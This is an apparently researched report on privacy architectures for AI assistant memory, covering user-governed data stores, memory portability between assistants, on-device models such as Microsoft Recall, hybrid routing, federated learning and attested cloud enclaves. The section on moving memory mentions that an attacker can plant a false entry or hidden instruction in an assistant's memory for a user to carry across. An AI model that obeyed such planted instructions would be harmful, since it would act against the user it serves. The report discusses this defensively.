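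Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common European position on smart glasses, citing gaps in protection for bystanders, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). Member states are also backing changes to the GDPR that would make it easier for companies to train AI on recordings from smart glasses. The changes would remove an unconditional right to object, though bystanders can hardly use that right if they don't know they were recorded.

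Household members may also need protection from the person who runs the devices. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "passive users" for people who live or work among smart devices but can neither control them nor see the data. They may be partners, children, tenants or domestic workers, and they often defer to the owner. The researchers interviewed 23 people, including users, designers and regulators, about using ChatGPT with an Alexa speaker to explain privacy settings. Participants hoped this would reduce the imbalance between owners and passive users, but the interviews did not test whether it would. A cleaner who understands the settings still cannot change them without the owner's permission.

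The five designs protect these people from different parties. With provider-held memory, the company's staff and contractors may see the friend. But the company can change the software on every pair of glasses at once, as Meta did to stop owners covering the light. Service silos keep her messages in the app where she sent them until the user connects that app to an assistant. With a user-governed store, the friend has no more say than before, and the store may bring her messages, photographs and voice together for the first time.

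A device-only design would have kept the accidental footage away from the reviewers in Kenya. An attested cloud could do the same if the software in the enclave neither kept the images nor passed them on. Either design would benefit bystanders, but would protect them only from the company. Someone whose partner controls the cameras at home gains nothing when the footage stays on the partner's phone. European data protection law may not help either, because it exempts purely household activity.

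None of the designs lets the friend decide whether the glasses record her. She depends on the user to leave the glasses off, or to keep only what the errand needs. If the glasses had transcribed the conversation themselves, saved the name of the clinic and discarded everything else, the store would never have held a record of her asthma. But the user could not later ask the assistant what else she had said.

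## A single store governed by the user

A user-governed store would hold the recorded conversation, calendar, mail and health history from the clinic example in one collection, under access rules set by the user. Each assistant would request the data it needed from the store instead of building its own file on the user.

Developers have tried to build such stores since the 1990s, mostly without success. Supporters now argue that language models have removed the main obstacles.

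### From infomediaries to pods

The first attempts were infomediaries, which dealt with businesses on their customers' behalf. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, the 1999 book *Net Worth* encouraged hopes that private contracts over personal data might make privacy law unnecessary. One infomediary, Lumeria, had customers supply their data by hand. Another, AllAdvantage, monitored its customers' activity and paid them for the data. Almost all of these ventures failed within five years.

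By the end of the 2000s, similar projects had appeared under names such as personal data stores, lockers and vaults. They often repeated earlier ideas. A white paper from one of them, Mydex, covered much of the same material as one that Lumeria had published a decade before.

Solid is the best-known current version of this approach. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, started it in the 2010s. The owner of a pod, Solid's term for a personal data store, decides which apps can read or change which data, and can withdraw that permission later. Ideally, an app works on the data in the pod and keeps no database of its own.

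### Why few people use them

Stanford HAI's report on a March 2026 workshop describes "substantial adoption barriers" for personal data stores but gives no number of users. Older figures for decentralised social networks show that such projects rarely catch on. Wikipedia listed about 40 of them in 2012. Narayanan and colleagues found only one set of standards that let different sites work together to any real extent, and only one site using it, identi.ca, had meaningful adoption.

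They suspected that the most common reason for failure was economic. Someone has to host a store, write apps for it and fix its security holes, and many designs gave nobody a financial reason to do so. Large central services can spread these costs over millions of users.

Infomediaries were also vulnerable to what economists call unravelling. An infomediary works only if customers and businesses both deal through it. If a shop offers a discount to customers who hand over their data directly, some will accept, leaving the infomediary with fewer customers and other shops with less reason to use it. Narayanan and colleagues were not sure that this explained the failures, because other intermediaries, such as employment agents, have survived.

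Standards were another obstacle. Two apps can share a pod only if they store data such as appointments or lists of friends in the same format. In 2012 developers had several competing standards just for identifying users. Agreeing on new standards was slow, whereas Facebook could add a feature in days or weeks.

Users also had to do too much. They often had to install software, and more control over their data meant more decisions about it. Someone with a pod has to decide whether a fitness app may read their weight, and for how long. A wrong setting might expose the data to strangers. Stanford HAI adds that pods have been hard to self-host, have had few apps and have offered poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language. People also tire of entering data by hand, and entries go stale unless something updates them.

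Perhaps people did not want the product. Narayanan and colleagues thought that users rarely choose a product for privacy alone, and advised developers to offer other advantages. *Data Portability Revisited* suggests instead that people who say they value their data, yet give it away, may lack practical tools to do otherwise.

The use of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, supports the first explanation. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative, a group that promotes moving data between services, complains that people are opening their drives and giving their access credentials to agents they do not understand. This is an impression rather than a survey finding, but it suggests that some people will readily pool their data in return for useful work, with or without safeguards.

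Some of the old obstacles matter less for an assistant. A store that helps one person's assistant can be useful on the first day, whereas a social network is useless until the user's friends join. A hosting company can take over backups and updates, though the user then depends on that company.

### The parts of a store built for assistants

The Stanford workshop's design has five components, which together keep assistants from reading the stored data directly.

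The memory store holds entries that a person can read. Each entry also has a time, a source, a category and a level of confidence, and the store may include embeddings. For the clinic visit, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Source | Category | Stated or inferred | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | Typed by the user in March | Health | Stated | High |
| A friend recommends Riverside Chest Clinic | Transcript from the glasses, Monday | Health | Stated | High |
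| Prefers morning appointments | Pattern in the calendar | Scheduling | Inferred | Medium |

The design strictly separates what the user stated from what a model inferred, and lets the user see and correct the inferences. Under this rule, ChatGPT's entry "User likes Nirvana" would be labelled as a guess.

The policy and authorisation service checks every request. An assistant presents a token, which is data that proves it has permission. The service verifies the token and limits access to the categories the token covers. The user can grant one-time or permanent access, and can revoke it.

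The context router then selects the entries that the task needs and removes unrelated details. Permission to read health entries might cover forty records, but the router should send only two or three. The policy service can follow fixed rules, but the router has to judge relevance, so it can make mistakes even when every permission is correct.

An audit and provenance log records which agent read or changed which entry, and when. It is append-only, so the system can add lines but not alter earlier ones. Finally, the interoperability interface is the set of commands assistants can use: add, search, update and delete. Each command goes through the policy service.

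The router is the hardest component to make private. According to Stanford HAI, most deployed memory systems rely on an outside company's model to filter and summarise records. A store built this way would send sensitive records to one company to decide which to withhold from another. The workshop report recommends combining fixed rules with small models that run close to the data, and using larger models only when the user explicitly allows it.

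### One request, from observation to serving

Stanford HAI divides the flow of data into observation, digestion and serving. Observation starts on Monday, when the glasses transcribe the conversation with the friend. With the user's permission, the system proposes new entries from the transcript, such as "A friend recommends Riverside Chest Clinic" and "This friend has asthma". The system links each entry to its source, and the user can delete the one about asthma.

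Digestion turns these proposals into lasting records. The software merges duplicates, connects the clinic's name to its address and resolves conflicts. For example, the health history may list a medicine that the user has told the assistant they no longer take. The store should keep the newer statement and a record of where both statements came from.

The store serves data on Wednesday, when the user asks for the appointment. The assistant sends a search with its token, which gives it access to the calendar, the doctor's letters and the list of medicines. The router returns the clinic's name, two free hours, the referral letter and the current medicines. It leaves out the friend's name and the user's other appointments. The log records what the assistant read. The assistant later adds the confirmed appointment to the store.

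The workshop report says that trust in the system must rest on rules the store can enforce, not on the goodwill of the apps that receive data. The store can enforce rules only on data that has not yet left it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes prototype agents that follow a user's stated privacy preferences. Users can check that an agent obeys if it acts only on their own machine, but if it runs on a company's servers, they have to trust the company's word that it deleted the session. Similarly, revoking the assistant's access on Thursday would stop the next search, but the referral letter might still be in the provider's logs.

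### The Human Context Protocol

A user-governed store is of little use if every assistant needs a custom connection to it. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South et al., 2025) proposes the Human Context Protocol (HCP), a shared method for AI systems to read and update a person's preferences. Stanford Digital Economy Lab is developing HCP as part of a collaboration with Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. An HCP server passes messages between an assistant and the software that manages the user's memory, and offers the assistant three tools.

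Schema definition shows the model how the store represents preferences. Preference search finds those relevant to a request, and preference update adds or changes them. An assistant booking the clinic visit might learn from the schema that the store has a section on appointments, then search it and find that the user prefers mornings. If the user mentions a new job with early shifts, the assistant can update the entry, and a different assistant will see the change.

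An earlier version of the proposal, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, calls for preferences written in ordinary language, sharing limited to a set scope, and permissions that users can revoke. Users would also state their preferences directly instead of having companies infer them from behaviour, which would avoid many false guesses. But Dash and colleagues found that people seldom ask ChatGPT to remember something. An HCP store might therefore stay nearly empty unless assistants wrote most of the entries, which would bring back the guessing.

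Loyal Agents, the project behind the collaboration, lists an open-source demonstration of agents exchanging preferences through HCP. The demonstration shows that the exchange is technically possible, but it cannot show whether the makers of ChatGPT or Gemini would connect to such a server. Shah and colleagues present their prototype as a basis for discussion. The lab still describes a reference implementation, which other developers could copy or test against, as a goal. A related project, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Personal Portable Memory*, aims to develop the standards and governance around it.

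HCP is designed to work with any memory software, so an assistant's provider could run both the server and the memory behind it, and read everything. The protocol also deals mainly with preferences, so the referral letter would probably have to come from somewhere else, such as a pod.

### The argument for separating the store from the AI

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that AI companies should not hold users' personal data, because building a good model and protecting data require different skills. AI companies concentrate on how well their models perform, while a secure store needs cryptography, access control and auditing. If different organisations handle the two, each can improve its part without waiting for the other.

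Schneier is particularly concerned with integrity, which means that data is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. He wants a store that can take in data from many sources, including other systems' inferences, and supply it to any AI model the user chooses. Users should control access in detail and be able to see who has read what. The store should resist attempts to plant false entries or steal real ones, and people should be able to use it without security training.

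He also wants the store to prove to outsiders that its data is accurate. If an assistant negotiates a bank loan, for example, the bank will want evidence that the applicant's records are correct and complete. An employer's digital signature can show that a payslip is genuine, but not that the applicant has disclosed every debt. Proving completeness may require opening much more of the store than the user would like. Unravelling could then happen among users too. If applicants with good finances open more of their stores, refusing will begin to look suspicious, and others may feel forced to do the same.

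Separating the store from the assistant lets a user switch assistants without losing the archive, and a thief who breaks into the AI company gets only what the assistant has fetched and kept. Schneier's further claim that an AI cannot easily manipulate people who can see and correct its data is less convincing, because an accurate list of someone's worries could make that person easier to manipulate. He also assumes that a good assistant must be trained on everything its user does, but the assistant needed only a few records for the clinic visit.

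Schneier mentions in the essay that he works at Inrupt, where he is developing an extension of Solid. He therefore has a professional interest in the solution he recommends, though that does not make his argument wrong. His conclusion that this solution is the only way to get trustworthy assistants needs more evidence than he gives.

### Have language models removed the old obstacles?

Stanford HAI gives two reasons why a user-governed store is more feasible now. People can express and update preferences in ordinary language, which is easier than configuring software. And because agents now work across many apps, a shared store saves the user from explaining the same things to each one.

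*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that only the user can bring together data from rival platforms, because the platforms will not share it with one another. People could already download their data from Google or Amazon, but they received gigabytes of files that they could not use. An agent built on a language model can read those files without anyone first converting them to a common format. The user also knows things that no platform recorded, such as whether a laptop search was for work or a gift.

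Wang and colleagues tested the idea with 15 people who had downloaded their own data. In one task, an agent ranked the products a person bought over the following three months together with 40 others from related categories. With a year of Amazon data, the agent placed at least one real purchase in the top five in 86.6% of 351 cases. Adding Google and YouTube data raised this to 90.0%.

The other task gave clearer results. The agent recommended YouTube videos, and participants said whether they would want to watch each one, without knowing which data the agent had used. They wanted to watch 53.3% of the videos when the agent had only YouTube data, and 61.6% when it also had their Google searches, Amazon history and Twitter activity. Most of the gain came from suggestions outside their usual viewing, where the share rose from 45.3% to 58.3%.

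This is modest evidence that combining sources helps. The shopping cases came from only 15 people, so they were not independent, and the reported statistical significance is overstated unless the analysis accounted for this. The agent with combined data also had more data, and Wang and colleagues list separating the effect of more data from the effect of combining sources as an open problem. They compared their agent with the same kind of agent using one platform's data, not with Amazon's or YouTube's own recommendation systems, which learn from millions of customers. The experiment therefore cannot show that a person with a private store would get better recommendations than the platforms already provide.

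Other evidence suggests that language models are still poor at some of the work a store would give them. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) reports on 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgments. Models extracted unreliable facts about users and selected two to three times as many facts as people considered relevant. People rated the personalised answers no better than generic ones, although language models acting as judges scored them highly. Unreliable extraction would affect digestion, and selecting too many facts would affect the router, which is supposed to send as little as possible.

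Language models also do not remove the need for standards. In an example from the Stanford workshop report, a pupil called Alice switches maths apps and takes her learning profile with her, which rates her at 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. A model can read these scores in any file format, but it cannot determine from them how hard the first app's questions were. The two apps still need to agree on what a score means, or Alice may have to take a new test.

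Incentives are an even bigger problem. Stanford HAI notes that the companies best placed to build a detailed memory of their users gain the most from keeping it to themselves. O'Reilly's *Protocols and Power* describes how platforms can restrict their APIs, the interfaces through which other software requests data. Reddit, Twitter and Meta have closed off API access or begun charging for it. OpenAI does not let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories through an API, even if the user agrees.

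Wang and colleagues reply that the barriers to user-governed stores are temporary engineering problems, whereas platforms will always lack data from their rivals. But they also argue that platforms do as little as possible when regulators require them to share data. If so, awkward export tools are partly a business choice, and better AI will not make companies improve them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a user who gives the combined data to a cloud assistant may give one AI company a fuller profile than any platform ever had, a danger they hope local models and enclaves will prevent.

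Companies adopt open standards when they benefit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, already had more than 5,000 servers when O'Reilly published its essay, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support it. MCP makes assistants more capable, so the companies that make them have a reason to use it, but a standard for moving a user's memory to a competitor makes it easier for customers to leave.

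O'Reilly therefore calls for regulation modelled on European open banking, under which banks must give licensed companies free access to a customer's account data if the customer agrees. Memory is harder to define than a bank record, as O'Reilly acknowledges. A list of payments has much the same form at every bank, but an assistant's memory mixes conversations, files, habits and guesses.

### Moving memory between assistants

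People can still copy their memory from one assistant to another without a shared store. Anthropic and Google introduced tools for this in March 2026. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) presents Google's version as a way to try Gemini without starting over. The table shows what the three main assistants offer.

| Assistant | Bringing data in | Taking data out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No memory import; the user can upload an old chat file for reference in a single conversation | Chat history as a downloaded file; memory only by asking for it and copying the answer |
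| Claude | Memory, pasted in as text | Memory, copied from settings or a chat; chat history as a downloaded file |
| Gemini | Memory, pasted in as text; chat history from ChatGPT or Claude as a file of up to 5 GB | Memory through Google's general export tool, Takeout |

The entries on ChatGPT's lack of an import feature and Gemini's use of Takeout come from *Claude vs ChatGPT vs Gemini Memory*, a comparison by MemoryPlugin, which sells memory software. The companies' help pages support most of the other entries.

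ChatGPT had most of the market in 2025 by most measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, and its smaller rivals have made it easier to import data. Competition can therefore produce some portability without a law, at least towards companies trying to catch up. Tech Policy Press saw no significant lock-in at the time but thought it could develop as AI companies came under pressure to earn back their costs.

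Memory imports are technically very simple. Willison (2026) observed that Claude's import feature is a prompt. The user pastes it into the old assistant, which writes out what it remembers, and then pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the full text, which includes instructions to keep the user's own words and to confirm whether the list is complete. A language model also generates that confirmation, so it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. OpenAI warns that even the memory summary in ChatGPT's settings may omit details.

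The prompt calls for the date of each memory but not whether the user said it or the model inferred it, so a guess in the old assistant can look like a fact in the new one. The user may also copy across a false entry or hidden instruction that an attacker has planted.

Other details may be lost in a move to Claude, whose memory focuses on work. Anthropic warns that it may not keep unrelated personal details. Someone who switched before the clinic visit might find that Claude had kept their job title but not their penicillin allergy. They could add the allergy again by hand if they noticed it was missing.

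Importing whole conversations preserves more information, but also gives more of it to the new provider. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* states that Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. If the user once asked ChatGPT about a friend's asthma, Google receives that chat too. The import feature is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, even though European law gives people a right to take their data to another service.

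OpenAI's export is slower. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take seven days to arrive, the download link expires after 24 hours, and customers on Business and Enterprise plans cannot request it from their settings. TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude* adds that the file does not include memory in a clean form that another service could use. Memories, custom instructions and settings do not transfer even between two ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*.

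Several groups are working on better formats. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* describes a specification for exporting AI conversations with their context and metadata, and a registry for vetting the companies that send and receive them. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), in *Memory Belongs to the User*, propose an open standard for memory itself that would also let users verify deletion. They acknowledge in the full text, *Portable Memory*, that the standard is not yet widely adopted and lacks independent implementations and neutral governance. These proposals overlap with each other and with HCP, so developers again have several to choose from, much as they did in 2012.

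Even with a better format, switching assistants would only copy the user's data. The old provider keeps its memories and chats until the user deletes them, so someone who switches to protect their privacy may end up with profiles at two companies.

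## Keeping data and processing on the user's devices

In a device-only design, a language model on the user's phone or laptop reads the records stored there and writes the answer. The assistant does not routinely send personal data to a provider, so a user who switches assistants leaves no profile with the old provider.

If personal data is kept only on the user's device, the provider's staff and thieves who break into its servers won't find it on those servers. But other people and programs can still use the device that holds the data, as Microsoft's experience with Recall showed.

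### Microsoft Recall

Recall takes a screenshot of a Windows PC every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the owner search for anything that has appeared on the screen. It stores everything on the PC, but this did not make the data secure. Soon after Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, the researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that copied the screenshots from an unencrypted database. Microsoft put the launch on hold that June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

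Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign, in which Recall takes no screenshots unless the user turns it on. The PC encrypts the embeddings and each screenshot, using a separate key for each screenshot. A security chip protects the keys, and only software inside an enclave on the PC can use them. To search, the user signs in with Windows Hello, usually by face or fingerprint, and the enclave decrypts and releases only the results. This permission expires after a while. Filters try to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, and users can exclude particular apps and websites.

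Since Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025, a thief who removes the PC's drive, or a relative with a separate account, should find only encrypted files. Malware running in the owner's account is harder to stop. In March 2026 Hagenah sent Microsoft a new tool that attacks the program displaying Recall's results, rather than the encryption or the enclave. That program needs readable screenshots and runs outside the enclave. Once the owner has signed in, the tool inserts its own code into the program and requests the archive through Recall's normal channels, without needing administrator rights.

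Microsoft closed the case in April, replying that this behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with the company, because Recall works as Microsoft had described. The 2024 document does call the display program untrusted, but it also presents the time limit as a restriction on malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. Hagenah also reported extracting some screenshots without any Windows Hello sign-in, which is harder to reconcile with the published design.

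Recall makes a malware infection more damaging, whether or not this counts as a vulnerability. Malware can ordinarily record the screen only from the day it arrives, but with Recall it can also collect what the screen showed before then.

Microsoft may be changing its approach. Windows Central's *Microsoft is reevaluating its AI efforts on Windows 11* reported early in 2026 that the company planned to rework Recall. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an unannounced Microsoft app that saves only the pages, files and recordings a user selects. Malware could steal much less from such an archive. However, the test version can use cloud models, and other companies' AI tools may be able to read the saved items, so more of the data could leave the PC.

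### People with access to the device

After setup, Recall accepts a PIN in case the face or fingerprint sensor breaks, so a partner who knows the PIN may be able to search the archive. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) warn that abuse survivors may live with someone who can search the assistant's history. They add that journalists, clinicians and lawyers may have to give others access to the records on their devices. Deleting a chat beforehand may not help if traces remain on the device.

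On a work computer, the employer controls many of the settings. Microsoft removes Recall by default from commercially managed devices. Administrators can make it available, but only the employee can opt in to saving screenshots. This is a sensible default, but it covers only Recall, and the employer may still run other monitoring software on the same machine.

### The audit by Chung and Badhe

A phone's own assistant can also misuse data without an intruder, because it can combine what it reads in several apps. Chung and Badhe argue that running the model locally determines only where the computation happens. They identify six ways privacy can still fail, and the table applies them to the clinic visit.

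| Failure surface | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access expansion | An app or assistant reaches data outside its task | A calendar app gets an answer that the assistant drew from the user's mail |
| Context assembly and collapse | Information from one part of life affects another | The cough appears in a draft message to the user's manager |
| Inference amplification | The system produces a sensitive fact that no source stated | The assistant combines medicines and appointments and infers a chronic illness |
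| Persistence and secondary use | Data remains available after the task | A summary of the health history outlasts the booking |
| Actionable disclosure | The assistant acts on information it should not have used | The message to the clinic mentions the friend's asthma |
| Governance drift | Access, retention or routing changes after a review | An update starts sending difficult requests to a server |

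Chung and Badhe assess how well a product controls these failures by scoring it on five dimensions: limits on the data it reads; separation of contexts and restraint of inference; memory and retention; control over tools and fallback (the transfer of a request to a remote server); and accountability, including user control and the review of changes.

Scores run from 0 to 3. A 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing. Broad policies or settings score 1, and a documented control designed for the particular feature can receive a 2. A 3 requires an enforced control that has passed tests, including tests run after updates. If the evidence does not settle an important point, the score is "undetermined".

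They applied the method to four systems, using the companies' public documents. Apple Foundation Models lets apps use a model on the device, and Android AICore does the same with Google's Gemini Nano. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is an attested cloud for requests that need a larger model. The fourth system was Recall.

| System | Data access | Context and inference | Memory and retention | Tools and fallback | Accountability |
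|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models (2025 version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

All four systems score 1 on the first two dimensions because their documents describe broad limits, such as which account can make a request, but none that restrict an assistant to the data a particular task needs. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, for example, could still combine an appointment with an email and save what it infers.

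Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical scores, although Apple designed its system to discard each request and Microsoft designed Recall to build an archive. Both score 2 for retention because the documents specify what happens to the data. Their accountability scores are based on different evidence, since an outside firm had examined one part of Apple's system, the controls for provisioning its servers. The scores therefore describe documented controls and cannot be used to rank the products by how much privacy they provide. Chung and Badhe use them to decide what evidence to request next.

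The undetermined scores on tools and fallback matter most for a device-only design, because data might leave the device through either one. These scores are not evidence of secret transfers. It is unclear what notice users get when Recall requests information about web pages. Chung and Badhe want each company to specify what triggers a notice, who sees it and when, what kind of data is sent, and where it goes.

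Chung and Badhe both work at Google, which makes AICore. The colleague who checked their scoring method by rating the same four systems separately also works there. The two sets of ratings matched on 19 of 20 items, but 12 of those items came from dimensions on which every system got the same rating, so the agreement is weak evidence that the scoring method is reliable. The one disagreement was about AICore's accountability, and the final table uses the stricter rating. The comparison includes Apple's private cloud but leaves out Google's, Private AI Compute, although its design and an outside review were public.

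They also did not test any devices. Their sources excluded press coverage, so Hagenah's attack could not affect Recall's scores. The audit does not consider a malicious operating system maker, who could defeat all these controls with an update. The audit's central argument still holds, because a phone can put the wrong fact in a message without contacting a cloud server.

### How capable are local models?

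A phone has far less memory than a server, so it has to run a smaller model. Developers shrink models further by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Eight billion weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits each but 4 GB at 4 bits. The phone also needs working memory for the text of the conversation.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports scores for 41 quantised versions of small models, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The main score averages five tests of tool use, instruction following, knowledge, science and mathematics. Two models tied for the top score among those that ran on the phone, with 63 out of 100. LFM2.5-2.6B took 8.0 seconds to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) and write a short reply, while Nanbeige4.2-3B took 21.4 seconds.

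Users may have to wait for answers as good as these scores suggest, because some models do better by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to one minute of generation, Nanbeige4.2-3B fell from 63 to 18, and the best score under that limit was 47. The main tests also capped the context at 16,000 tokens, because a window of 64,000 does not fit in a phone's memory. An assistant on a phone therefore cannot read years of mail at once and has to search it for the right passages.

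Small models fall furthest behind cloud models on long tasks with many steps, and score close to zero on the ones that testers use to compare leading models. The clinic booking is easier, but it still takes about five steps: finding the clinic's name, a free hour, the letter and the medicines, then sending the request. The best phone model passed 77% of the tool-use tasks. If each step had an independent 77% chance of success, all five would succeed about 27% of the time (0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27). This is a rough illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and software can catch some mistakes. Small models also store few facts about the world, though this matters less when the answer is in the user's own records.

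Larger computers can run more capable models. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models of any size were four months behind the leading closed ones, but many of these downloadable models are too big for a home computer.

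Local models can improve without better hardware. *The LLM Time Machine* compares models that ran on the same laptop with 128 GB of memory. The best score on a knowledge and reasoning test rose from 71 in September 2024 to 86 in April 2026, and the newer model ran 2.7 times as fast. In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that leading capabilities reach laptops in three to four months and phones in 23 months. His laptop estimate looks optimistic compared with Epoch AI's.

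If on-device models trail cloud models by a constant delay, people who use only on-device models never have the newest abilities. The delay matters less for tasks that don't get harder over time, such as booking an appointment. Once a phone can do that reliably, a better cloud model adds little.

The maker of the operating system can also limit what an assistant does on the device. *Privacy Preserving Personal Assistant with On-Device Diarization and Spoken Dialogue System* (Chollet, Sansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone assistant for older people that could record a doctor's visit and explain it later. Its language model took from 15 seconds to more than a minute to respond, though newer phones and models have improved on this. Android also prevented the speech recogniser from sharing the microphone with the software that identified who was speaking, a problem that a better language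 model would not have solved.

### Storage, loss and several devices

A long history of screenshots takes up a lot of space. By default, Windows allots Recall 25 GB on a PC with 256 GB of storage, 75 GB on one with 512 GB, and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more, according to *Set maximum storage for snapshots used by Recall*. Windows starts deleting screenshots when that space is full. Users can change the limit, according to Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space*.

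Users can also lose their history when they lose or replace a device. ITPro's *Recall arrives for Intel and AMD devices after months of controversy* quotes Microsoft's warning that it cannot restore screenshots after a user resets a PC or moves to a new one. Microsoft does not have the keys to the screenshots, so it cannot read or recover them. A backup would help only if the user also kept a key somewhere other than the lost device.

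Using several devices creates a similar problem. The glasses and phone recorded the friend's recommendation on Monday, but the user typed the request on a laptop. Unless the devices synchronise, the laptop cannot find the clinic's name. They could exchange data directly when they are switched on at the same time, or through a server that stores only encrypted copies.

For *OmniQuery*, Li, Zhang and Ma (2025) spent a month collecting 299 questions that 29 people wanted to ask about their photos, screenshots and videos. The researchers classified nearly three-quarters of the questions as needing context beyond the content of a single item. For example, one person asked which meat they had ordered on their last visit to a particular restaurant. That share includes some questions that a photo's date or location could answer, so it overstates the need to combine records. Even so, an assistant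 with access to only one device will miss some answers, but giving it access to all of them creates more opportunities for the failures Chung and Badhe describe.

### Hybrid routing

Hybrid routing uses a local model for private material and a cloud model for work the device cannot do well. For the clinic visit, the local model searches the transcript, calendar and letters. It then removes details the cloud model does not need, or replaces them with placeholders such as "Clinic A" and "Doctor B". The cloud model receives this reduced request and returns a plan or a draft message. The phone then puts the real names back and sends the message to the clinic.

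The provider no longer receives the whole letter or the friend's name. But it still learns that this account asked for help with a chest appointment, and when. Removing the user's name from the text achieves little if the user is signed in. Several reduced requests over a month could also reveal an illness that none of them mentioned.

A cloud model cannot usefully answer some requests if the phone removes the sensitive details. For example, it cannot check whether two medicines interact without their names. The phone has to send the names, try to answer the request itself or decline it. The local model, which is the weaker of the two, controls what the cloud model receives and may make the wrong choice.

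Chollet and colleagues used a simple form of hybrid routing in which the assistant kept private conversations on the phone and anonymised its web searches. Anonymising works better for a question about history than for one about a rare disease in a small town, where the question could identify the user. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Combodied Agents* that designs for on-device agents often leave the limits on memory and sharing vague. Chung and Badhe recommend recording the destination, the type of data, the notice given to the user and the promised retention period each time a request goes to a remote server. Users could then check how often a supposedly local assistant relies on the cloud, but the record would also need protection.

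### Federated learning

Federated learning improves a shared model using updates that devices send to a server instead of raw data. It is not used to answer individual users' requests. A phone might train its copy of the model on corrections to misheard speech and send the server the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes from all the phones, adds the average to the model and sends the updated model back to the phones for another round.

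In a common version, phones with more training examples count for more:

w_new = w_old + Σ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here w is the model's list of weights, Δₖ is the change from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total across all phones. If there are two phones, one with 100 examples and the other with 300, their changes count for a quarter and three-quarters of the average.

Model updates can still reveal something about the user's data. In some text models, training changes the entries for words in the user's text and leaves most others untouched, so an update can show which words the person used. Someone who sees updates may also be able to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Chung and Badhe cite a 2019 analysis by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr of such inference attacks on federated learning.

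Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Suppose one phone's change to a weight is 3 and another's is 5. The phones share a secret random number, say 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 10 and −2, which reveal only the total, 8. With two phones, however, an owner who learns the total can subtract their own change to find the other's, so the method needs large groups. Developers can also add random noise to limit how much any one person's data affects the result, but too much noise makes the model less accurate.

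In federated learning, the server can usually still identify which phones took part, and the finished model may retain traces of unusual training examples. Federated learning also cannot replace an assistant's memory. It might improve how a model handles requests for appointments, but the phone would still have to find the user's referral letter and send it to the clinic.

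## Processing personal data in sealed cloud hardware

Hybrid routing strips private details from a request before it leaves the phone, which makes some questions impossible to answer. An attested cloud receives those details, but only inside an enclave whose memory the provider's staff should not be able to read. In the clinic example, a large model could see the names of the user's current medicines and check whether the new prescription interacts with them.

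Ordinary encryption can't achieve this, because a language model needs readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's system in 2024, describes what can go wrong in a normal cloud service. The provider may promise not to log requests, but outsiders can't check this, and a new version of the software could start logging them by accident. An administrator who copies data from a failing server could also copy users' requests.

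### From the phone to the enclave and back

When a server in an attested cloud starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key tied to the chip. If the provider replaced the approved program with one that copies referral letters, the hash would change. In the test system described in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the main processor and the graphics chip must each prove they are genuine, because the user's text passes through both.

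Anything the server loads after the measurement can undermine it. Before Meta launched Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, the security firm Trail of Bits found that the enclave read a settings file the measurement did not cover (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). A malicious employee could have used the file to run code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Meta now restricts what the file can contain.

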